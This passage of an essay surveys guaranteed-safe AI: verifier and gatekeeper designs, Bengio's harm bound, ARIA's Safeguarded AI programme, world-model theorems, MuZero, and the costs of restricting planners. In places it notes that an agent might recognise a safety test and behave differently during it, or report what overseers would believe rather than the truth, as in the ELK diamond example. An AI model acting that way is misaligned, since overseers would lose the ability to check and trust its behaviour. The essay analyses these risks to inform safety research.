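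Ammann suggests pairing the AI with a simple backup controller. The verifier then only has to prove that, over the next couple of steps, the AI won't put the system in a state the backup can't recover it from. If that proof fails, the backup takes over. The world model needs to be accurate only a few moments ahead, which suits a power grid or a moving robot, but not an AI whose advice causes harm years later.

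### Scientist AI and the most alarming plausible theory

Yoshua Bengio, who also co-wrote the paper, doesn't want to depend on a single world model. He proposes a *Scientist AI* that would try to explain the world rather than act in it. It would weigh many theories by their posterior probabilities and use them to estimate how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm.

Suppose three theories about the warehouse's fast push survive the evidence:

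| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance that a fast push injures someone |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody is near the door | 90% | 0.1% |
| Somebody is near the door but moves away in time | 9% | 2% |
| Somebody is near the door and can't always move in time | 1% | 60% |

The average risk, weighted by probability, is 0.87%. If the engineers accept risks of up to 1%, they will approve the push, even though the risk is 60% under the last theory.

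Bengio's harm bound is instead the highest risk predicted by any theory that is still plausible. If the true theory is among the plausible ones, the real risk can't exceed this bound. Here the bound is 60%, so the guardrail blocks the push.

Engineers can use Bayesian mathematics to decide which theories count as plausible. If the true theory has a prior probability p, the chance that its posterior probability ever falls below δ × p is at most δ. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 10% and the engineers want to be 99% sure of keeping it, so δ is 1%. They then have to consider every theory with a posterior of at least 0.1%. The bound holds however long the AI collects data, and even if its earlier actions affected that data.

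With more theories, this rule can become extremely cautious. If the true theory might have had a prior probability of one in a million, the engineers must take into account every theory with a posterior above one in 100 million. One of these will often predict that an ordinary delivery will end in disaster, so the guardrail will block almost everything.

The theories used to compute the bound also have to include the true one, or one that predicts at least as much harm. Otherwise the posterior can concentrate on a wrong theory, as it did for the agent that kept betting on the wrong side of a coin. Every theory has to represent injury in a way that people can find, so that they can read off the risk it predicts.

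Computing the exact posterior is usually impossible, so Dalrymple and colleagues describe an approximation that Bengio favours. A neural network learns to propose theories at rates close to their posterior probabilities. More training should bring it closer to the true posterior, and training can continue while the system is in use. To keep the theories readable, developers could favour those that change little when translated into ordinary language and back. But the proof of the bound assumes exact probabilities. A network that rarely proposes the one theory that predicts harm could miss it entirely, so a guarantee would also require a limit on the network's error.

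### Will the real world fit into a proof?

Dickson's main criticism is that mathematical proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. For example, engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They showed that certain kinds of bug wouldn't make the program fail, but not that the landing would succeed or that the computer's hardware would keep working. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

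Dickson adds that a model also needs data about the current state of the world. Researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would need 1.4 million petabytes. Dickson uses this estimate to challenge Max Tegmark and Omohundro's claim in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that social systems, like physical and digital ones, "can be precisely modeled as formal systems".

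Ammann answers that a model can be correct without being precise. For example, a model might give only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a machine's temperature. If that limit is correct, engineers can rely on it without knowing the exact temperature or the position of every molecule. This reply is strong where a simple limit is enough to guarantee safety, but much weaker where safe and dangerous actions look alike. Suppose an AI writes software, and a rule forbids it to tamper with the screen that shows people which programs are running. The world model must recognise any program that exploits a flaw in the operating system, including undiscovered flaws. A cautious model that couldn't distinguish such programs from safe ones would have to block all software.

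Steven Byrnes raises a related problem, which is that proving an AI won't harm people requires a definition of a person that works in any future the AI might create. He is mildly sceptical that anyone can write such definitions for the things we care about. For example, the warehouse engineers could define the packer as whoever wears her radio badge. This definition fails if a plan leads her to leave the badge in a drawer, because the model then predicts that no one can get hurt.

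A sceptic raised a similar doubt with Dalrymple in an exchange included in *All of davidad's Comments + Replies*, pointing out that almost anything an AI does will influence the future in countless small ways. The system must allow these influences but forbid propaganda, and the sceptic couldn't see how it would tell them apart. Dalrymple answered that he doesn't expect existing verification methods to scale well, and that the hard part is finding a good framework for building world models.

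One of the 2024 paper's two more general replies is that an AI can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require the world to be predictable enough for good models to exist. But the AI needs to predict only the results of the plan it has chosen, while the verifier's model has to be right about every plan the verifier might approve. The AI's model could also be unreadable to humans.

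The other reply is that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world. Developers who test a system on 10,000 tasks assume that the next task will resemble them. People can read the assumptions in a written world model, argue about them and correct them. This advantage is a good reason to compare guaranteed safe AI with testing on equal terms. But writing the assumptions down doesn't make them true, and critics are right that the word "guaranteed" makes them easy to forget.

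Hatfield-Dodds attended the workshop where the paper was drafted and declined an offer of co-authorship. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he complains that advocates refer to simple, well-understood fields when they argue that the method is feasible, and to powerful general AI when they argue that it is important. Ammann's list of uses partly supports this complaint, since it includes power grids and supply chains but excludes chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds goes too far in thinking that a real guarantee would make it pointless to monitor a system for surprises. The guarantee applies only while the model is right, and monitoring is one way to find out when it isn't.

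### ARIA's £59 million test

The largest test of these ideas in this report is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), with Dalrymple as its first director. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024) proposed using advanced AI to help people build a "gatekeeper", a specialised AI that would predict the real-world effects of an autonomous agent's actions and keep the agent within agreed limits.

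The three parts of ARIA's programme would develop the mathematical tools for writing world models, specifications and proofs, train AI systems to use those tools, and apply the results to physical systems. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part of the programme shortly before applications for its main phase closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought that ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the skills the programme had planned to pay for, and that ARIA would probably have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million to the mathematical tools.

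ARIA later dropped its plans for a second phase of projects on physical systems. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the original aim was to demonstrate a much safer way to offer AI to the public than a general-purpose chat service. This plan assumed that companies might hold back AI with both good and dangerous uses, which ARIA concluded had proved false. ARIA let existing first-phase projects finish. In one, a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes involved.

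Ammann then took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In May 2026, Ammann set out a new plan in *Safeguarded AI* to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity and software that attackers can't break into. She says the programme changed direction because AI has advanced faster than expected and an international agreement to use gatekeepers has become less likely in the time available.

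World models remain part of the plan. Ammann wants a common language in which people and AI systems can describe software, machines and physical processes, including both known probabilities and possibilities whose probabilities nobody knows. She expects AI to do more and more of the proving, while people check the specifications and assumptions. For some scientific models, such as those of ecosystems, she suggests checking consistency instead of correctness. This is a much weaker requirement, because a consistent model can still be wrong about the world.

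ARIA did not list a failed attempt to build a good enough world model among its reasons for the cancellations, so they are not evidence for or against the idea. By dropping the second phase, ARIA gave up a chance to find out how well guarantees about physical systems hold up in practice. The cancellations do show that the original strategy depended on timing. Companies released powerful AI before ARIA could demonstrate a gatekeeper, and Dickson had already warned that help from advanced AI might come too late for formal verification.

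Cybersecurity is a much easier setting for proofs, because engineers can change the software until it matches the model. In an earlier US programme, researchers verified parts of the software that controlled a helicopter, and those parts withstood long attempts to break into them. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a firewall proven to work, which could protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems. Ammann hopes to move on to such physical systems later.

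Successfully using AI to verify a firewall would show that AI can make proofs easier to produce, and the firewall might make it harder for a rogue AI to spread between computers. But this would reveal little about whether anyone can model people well enough to protect them from an AI that understands them. For example, an attacker could still get past a verified firewall by persuading an employee to reveal the password.

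## How much ability does the restriction cost, and can it be enforced?

Companies released powerful AI without waiting for ARIA's gatekeeper, so an agent that plans in a hand-coded model will have to compete with agents that don't. How well it competes depends on how much an agent must know about the world to be good at many tasks. A theorem from 2025 partly answers that question, and also helps show whether an agent is really planning in the model that people gave it.

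### What a capable agent must know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve enough different goals must contain an accurate model of its environment, no matter how its developers trained it.

The theorem's environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. The transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A simple goal is to reach one of a set of states, or to take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, and the number of goals in the sequence is its *depth*, n. A task can also offer several sequences, and the agent succeeds by completing any one of them.

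The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal of depth n or less, it must satisfy

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

where δ is a failure rate between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, for example, the agent succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent. Someone who only sets the agent goals and watches its actions can then estimate every transition probability P in the environment, with an error of at most

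√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a push through the warehouse's door D2, with P = 0.90, the limits are:

| Depth of goals, n | Best possible agent (δ = 0) | At least half as good (δ = 0.5) | At least a tenth as good (δ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| 181 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 1,801 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Even an agent that usually fails must have accurate information if it can pursue very deep goals.

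The proof makes the agent bet on how often it will succeed. Suppose the robot has to push the box through D2 20 times, bringing it back after each success. If its first move is to turn left, it wins if at most r pushes succeed. If it turns right, it wins if more than r succeed. With a true success rate of 90%, the chance of more than 17 successes is 68%, and the chance of more than 18 is 39%. The best agent therefore turns right for every r up to 17 and left from 18 onwards, and an observer can infer from this switch that the success rate is about 18/20. An agent that put the rate at 50% would turn left from r = 10, even though the chance of at most 10 successes is less than one in 100,000. A competent agent can't make mistakes that large, so its switching point has to be close to the best agent's.

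Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their accuracy improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

### A poor model, or a second one

An agent held to a poor model will fail at some goals. Suppose the warehouse robot works only in the mornings, when pushes through D2 succeed 80% of the time, but its official model still puts the rate at 90%. Offered the bet with r = 17, it turns right because it calculates a 68% chance of winning. Its real chance is 21%, and turning left would have given it a 79% chance. More search doesn't help, because every search uses the same wrong number.

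The error doesn't affect the robot's performance on tasks that don't depend on it. For example, the three-step plan is the best way to deliver the box whether pushes succeed 80% or 90% of the time. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) build their version of the theorem around this point in *World Models in Pieces*. They certify an agent's knowledge one transition at a time, and note that agents often succeed with a completely wrong model of things their tasks don't depend on. They also prove that no suboptimal agent whose choices depend only on its goal and the current state can meet a fixed standard at every depth. A restricted agent is therefore not unusual in failing somewhere, and what matters is whether it fails at the tasks people want done.

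If the robot wins its morning bets even though its official model is wrong, the information behind its choices must come from somewhere else in the system. The bets are a strict test because the robot must commit before the first push. Ordinary success is weaker evidence, since a robot that simply tries again after each failed push may deliver every box without any information about packers or mornings.

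### What the theorem leaves out

An agent that looks only one step ahead needs no such model. To get the box through a door at the next step, it only has to know which action is most likely to work. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover from its behaviour how likely each action is to work.

The original proof also requires an agent that sees everything and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both conditions. Cifuentes points out that this is a weaker result than it sounds, because an agent that knows the odds but can't navigate can still win the bets by choosing a side and then moving at random until it has made enough attempts. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) shows that an agent must contain the information if it does well on average over a suitable set of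 bets. But Nayebi stresses that no theorem of this type covers distinctions that the agent's goals never test. So, as the engineers were hoping, a robot that is good at moving boxes may know nothing about the packer.

Nayebi also proved that even a perfectly recovered model doesn't generally determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on the same occasion. Farquhar and colleagues' method for protecting the packer needs this information to work out where she would have been if the robot had waited.

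The theorem shows that the information is present, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Researchers have to look inside a learned component to find out whether it plans.

### When the official model is indifferent

Many practical systems combine a hand-coded planner with neural networks that recognise objects, suggest plans or estimate how well a situation will turn out. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero is a well-known example. People gave it the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and it taught itself to suggest moves and evaluate positions. Its successor MuZero searches in much the same way. At each step of a simulated game, the search tries the action with the highest value of

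Q(a) + c × p(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Q(a) is the average result of action a so far, p(a) is the probability the network gives it, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries, and c is a number that changes slowly with N. After the search, the program usually plays the action it tried most often.

Suppose the warehouse robot plans like this and has a horn, which its hand-written model treats as having no effect. "Sound the horn, then push" and "wait, then push" lead to the same predicted states, so they have the same Q. But the network that suggests actions was trained on camera images and past deliveries, and it gives the horn a probability of 95%. With Q equal, the search will spend about 760 of its 800 tries on the horn, so the robot will sound it and frighten the packer.

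The hand-written model can rank two plans only if they differ in something it represents. Plans that differ only in what the model omits are tied, and the network chooses between them. A hybrid system can therefore leave the network to decide exactly the questions that the engineers tried to keep out of the planning.

A network that estimates values can cause the same problem by valuing situations where the packer has left more highly. A network that recognises objects can too, if the engineers train it on delivery success instead of labelled images. It might learn to report D2 as closed whenever the packer is there, so that the planner waits. This is a form of concept leakage. It happens to help the packer here, but the decision to wait comes from a part of the system that is only supposed to describe the scene.

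### Planning inside the network

In these examples the network needs only habits, but networks can also learn to plan. *Sokoban* is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get them stuck. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes an agent that learned the game without an explicit world model. Its internal activity contained plans for moving the boxes. The agent built these plans forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and changed them when they turned out to be infeasible.

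The kind of chess network that suggests moves to a search program can also look ahead on its own. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) reports evidence that one such network considers moves up to seven steps ahead. This undermines the idea of making a planner safer by limiting how far it searches. If engineers limit the search to two moves but evaluate the final positions with a network that looks seven moves ahead, the whole system looks about nine moves ahead.

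However, evidence that a network plans doesn't settle how it will behave. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that a chess network's learned preferences for certain moves can override the result of its look-ahead. It also cites research in which networks did arithmetic by combining many rules of thumb, even though the task seems to call for a step-by-step method.

The warehouse engineers can check more directly whether the robot uses knowledge outside its official model. If it plans only in terms of rooms and boxes, its choices can't depend on anything else. They can put the robot and the box in the same rooms many times, with a dummy in the doorway half the time. If the robot sounds its horn more often when the dummy is there, some part of the system is using information that the official model lacks. They could also replace the network's suggestions with random ones and see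 how much worse the robot performs, or offer it bets about things outside its model.

These tests work only for omitted facts that somebody thinks to vary, and a capable agent that recognised the test could behave differently during it. Restricting what the networks receive is more reliable. If the network that estimates values receives only which rooms the robot and the box are in, it has to give the same estimate whether or not the packer is there. AlphaZero's network receives only the state of the game, so any planning it does internally is about chess. People can therefore enforce a narrow model, but they have to restrict every learned part as well as the planner, and they lose whatever those parts would have contributed with more information.

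### AlphaZero had the rules and MuZero didn't

AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out the position after each move, list the legal moves, and recognise the end of the game. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues introduced MuZero, which replaced all three uses of the rules with one learned network. MuZero's internal states only have to help it predict rewards, good moves and the final result, so they don't have to correspond to board positions.

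MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go, with less computation for each position it evaluated. It also learned to play 57 Atari video games without having their rules to search with. Its median score was about 20 times that of human testers and slightly higher than that of the best earlier system, which it beat on 42 of the games.

The comparison suggests that complete hand-written rules don't reduce ability, but also give no lasting advantage at board games. In *MiniZero*, Wu, Guei and colleagues (2023) ran both methods in a single framework on Othello and a small version of Go, and concluded that the better choice may depend on the game. The restriction reduces ability where people can't write complete rules.

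But MuZero needed a great deal of experience to learn without a hand-coded model. Its main Atari results took 20 billion frames of play, which is more than ten years at 60 frames per second. A version designed to use less data still needed 200 million frames, or about 39 days. A robot can't learn how packers react through years of trial and error, because it would collide with them.

MuZero's model is also much less general than the rules it replaced. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained MuZero on three simple tasks and tested how well its model predicted the results of different ways of playing. The predictions got worse as the play became less like the play in training. MuZero still performs well because the network that suggests actions steers the search towards familiar ones, where the model is more accurate.

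Some safety proposals use a world model to check plans. A verifier has to judge strange plans as well as ordinary ones, and a learned model like MuZero's is least reliable on strange ones. The rules of chess are equally reliable for every legal move, including moves no sensible player would make. A learned model can therefore help an agent win games as well as a hand-written one does, yet be much less reliable for checking plans.

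### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known argument against built-in knowledge in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that researchers repeatedly build their own understanding of a subject into AI systems, which helps at first, but that progress then levels off and simpler methods that can use more computing power overtake these systems. In chess, programs that searched enormous numbers of positions beat programs built around human strategy. Speech recognition, Go and computer vision followed a similar course, with learning playing a larger part. Because computing power keeps getting cheaper, Sutton concluded that researchers should build in only general methods for search and learning, and let the system discover what the world contains.

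MuZero, which appeared later that year, fits his argument well. So do the language models that learned video games as well as EMPA did, without its built-in notions of objects and goals.

Rodney Brooks, who had attacked hand-written models in 1991, disagreed with Sutton in a reply called *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that the networks behind the success of computer vision depend on *convolution*, which looks for the same patterns in every part of an image. People built in the assumption that a cat is still a cat wherever it appears in the image. Sutton himself had mentioned convolution as one of the few assumptions that modern vision systems keep. MuZero also relies on convolution, as well as a search procedure that people designed and a list of the legal moves in the current position.

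Brooks's example, convolution, assumes much less than a list of rooms and doors does, so it shows that some built-in structure can last but not that detailed world models can. Tasks with little data provide better evidence for detailed models. TiPToP, the robot planner with hand-written actions, beat a network trained on 350 hours of demonstrations, but lost to a network trained on enough data from the same simulators. These results fit Sutton's prediction that built-in knowledge helps mainly in the short term.

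The prediction assumes that a learner can eventually get the data it needs. More computers can produce more data about video games, but they can produce more data about fatal accidents or the effects of a new drug over 20 years only if somebody already has an accurate simulator. People may therefore keep using hand-written models longest in the areas where mistakes do the most harm.

### Do language agents need an explicit model?

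Language models learn a lot about how the world works from text, so an explicit world model may add little. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine image-understanding models the option of testing an action before taking it. On four interactive tasks, including Sokoban and simulated robot manipulation, the test ran in an exact copy of the environment, so its predictions were correct.

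Most of the models still did worse on average when they had this option, and the exceptions were all in the GPT-5 family. Some models used the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases, and others misread its results. Making the models simulate every action first didn't reliably help either. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may handle simulators better. But the experiment shows that access to an accurate world model doesn't make an agent plan with it, let alone plan only with it.

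An explicit model seems to help more when the system compares it with the agent's own expectations. Song and Cai (2026) did this in *Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* for jobs made up of interdependent tasks. People fixed the form of the model, in which each task is pending, active, completed, failed or skipped, and a small network learned how actions change these labels. The language agent had to reconsider when it imagined a very different result from the one the network predicted. The combined system completed 83.8% of jobs, compared with 66.8% for a language agent alone. The small model was less successful when it planned by itself.

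In their large tests, Song and Cai used a program that imitated the errors of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, instead of a real language model, so their result may not hold for current agents. In Rodionov's tests on puzzle games, a strong 2026 model did nearly as well with only a written description of the game as with a tested program. The benefit of an explicit model seems to shrink as language models improve, at least on tasks they can already do well.

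### The diamond and the camera

Hand-written models might also limit an agent's ability because the best way to predict the world may not use human concepts. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, examined this possibility in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI would correctly predict that the camera will keep showing a diamond, and some of its internal calculations might reflect that the diamond is gone. People want to train the AI to report this. But if they can check its answers only by looking through the camera, the training will reward an AI that says what they would believe just as much as one that tells the truth.

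An *ontology mismatch* makes this harder. The AI's calculations may contain nothing that corresponds to "the diamond". If it predicts the camera image by tracking patterns of light, or something people have never thought of, somebody has to decide which combinations of whatever it tracks count as the diamond being there. Making the AI use the concept from the start would avoid this translation, but the AI's predictions would get worse if the concept fits the world badly. MuZero shows that a planner can succeed without human concepts, since its internal states don't have to mean anything to people. A network may still develop some of these concepts, as researchers found when they picked out the Sokoban agent's plans for individual boxes. But Sokoban is an easy case, because people designed the game around boxes.

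Richens and colleagues suggest that their theorem could help, because it guarantees that people can extract a world model from any sufficiently capable agent. The extracted model would also be in human terms, since people choose the states that the bets are about. But people also have to determine who won each bet, and if they check for the diamond by looking at the camera, they will train and test the agent on bets about the camera, and the extracted model will predict camera images.

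The method would also need too many bets. Even the warehouse, with nine states and two actions, has 162 possible transitions, so at 20 bets each it would need 3,240. The loop of 20 machines has about a trillion transitions for each action, so it would need about 20 trillion bets per action. Richens and colleagues call for methods that can handle larger environments.

### Who can afford a weaker planner?

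Steven Byrnes thinks competition will undermine most restrictions on what an AI can plan. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, he argues that people built language, science and industry without anyone to teach them, that there is a "quadrillion-dollar market" for AI that can do the same, and that if one type of AI can't, somebody will eventually build another that can. If a company keeps pausing its AI to study changes in the AI's world model, he expects it to lose to a rival that runs 100,000 copies at full speed.

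The general-agents theorem supports part of this argument. An AI that founds companies and invents new sciences has to achieve deep and varied goals, so it needs an accurate model of whatever those goals depend on, which will usually include people. Nobody can currently write such a model by hand, so restricting the AI to a hand-written model would remove much of the ability that buyers want.

The argument is much weaker for narrow tasks. Valentin Forch answered Byrnes that self-driving cars and other robots would be very valuable without that kind of general ability. Byrnes does not object to ruthless planners that play chess or design chips. In aviation, people already accept a great deal of extra work to check a system that gives only a few kinds of advice.

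Whether a company will pay for the restriction depends on who bears the cost of accidents. Suppose a fleet of warehouse robots earns $10 million a year unrestricted and $8 million restricted, and the restriction cuts the yearly chance of a disaster from 1% to 0.1%. If a disaster costs the company $500 million, its average yearly loss falls from $5 million to $0.5 million, so the restricted fleet is worth $2.5 million a year more. If the company pays only $50 million and other people bear the rest, the unrestricted fleet is worth about $1.5 million a year more to the company. Strict liability or safety regulation could therefore make hand-written models worthwhile in high-stakes work even when they reduce performance considerably.

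Byrnes worries mainly about an AI that could kill everyone, which is damage no company could pay for. Restricting warehouse robots, aircraft and power grids would make those systems safer, but it wouldn't stop someone else from building an unrestricted AI for the larger market. Forch's answer is a collective ban on superintelligence, which would need the kind of international cooperation that ARIA came to think less likely in the time available.
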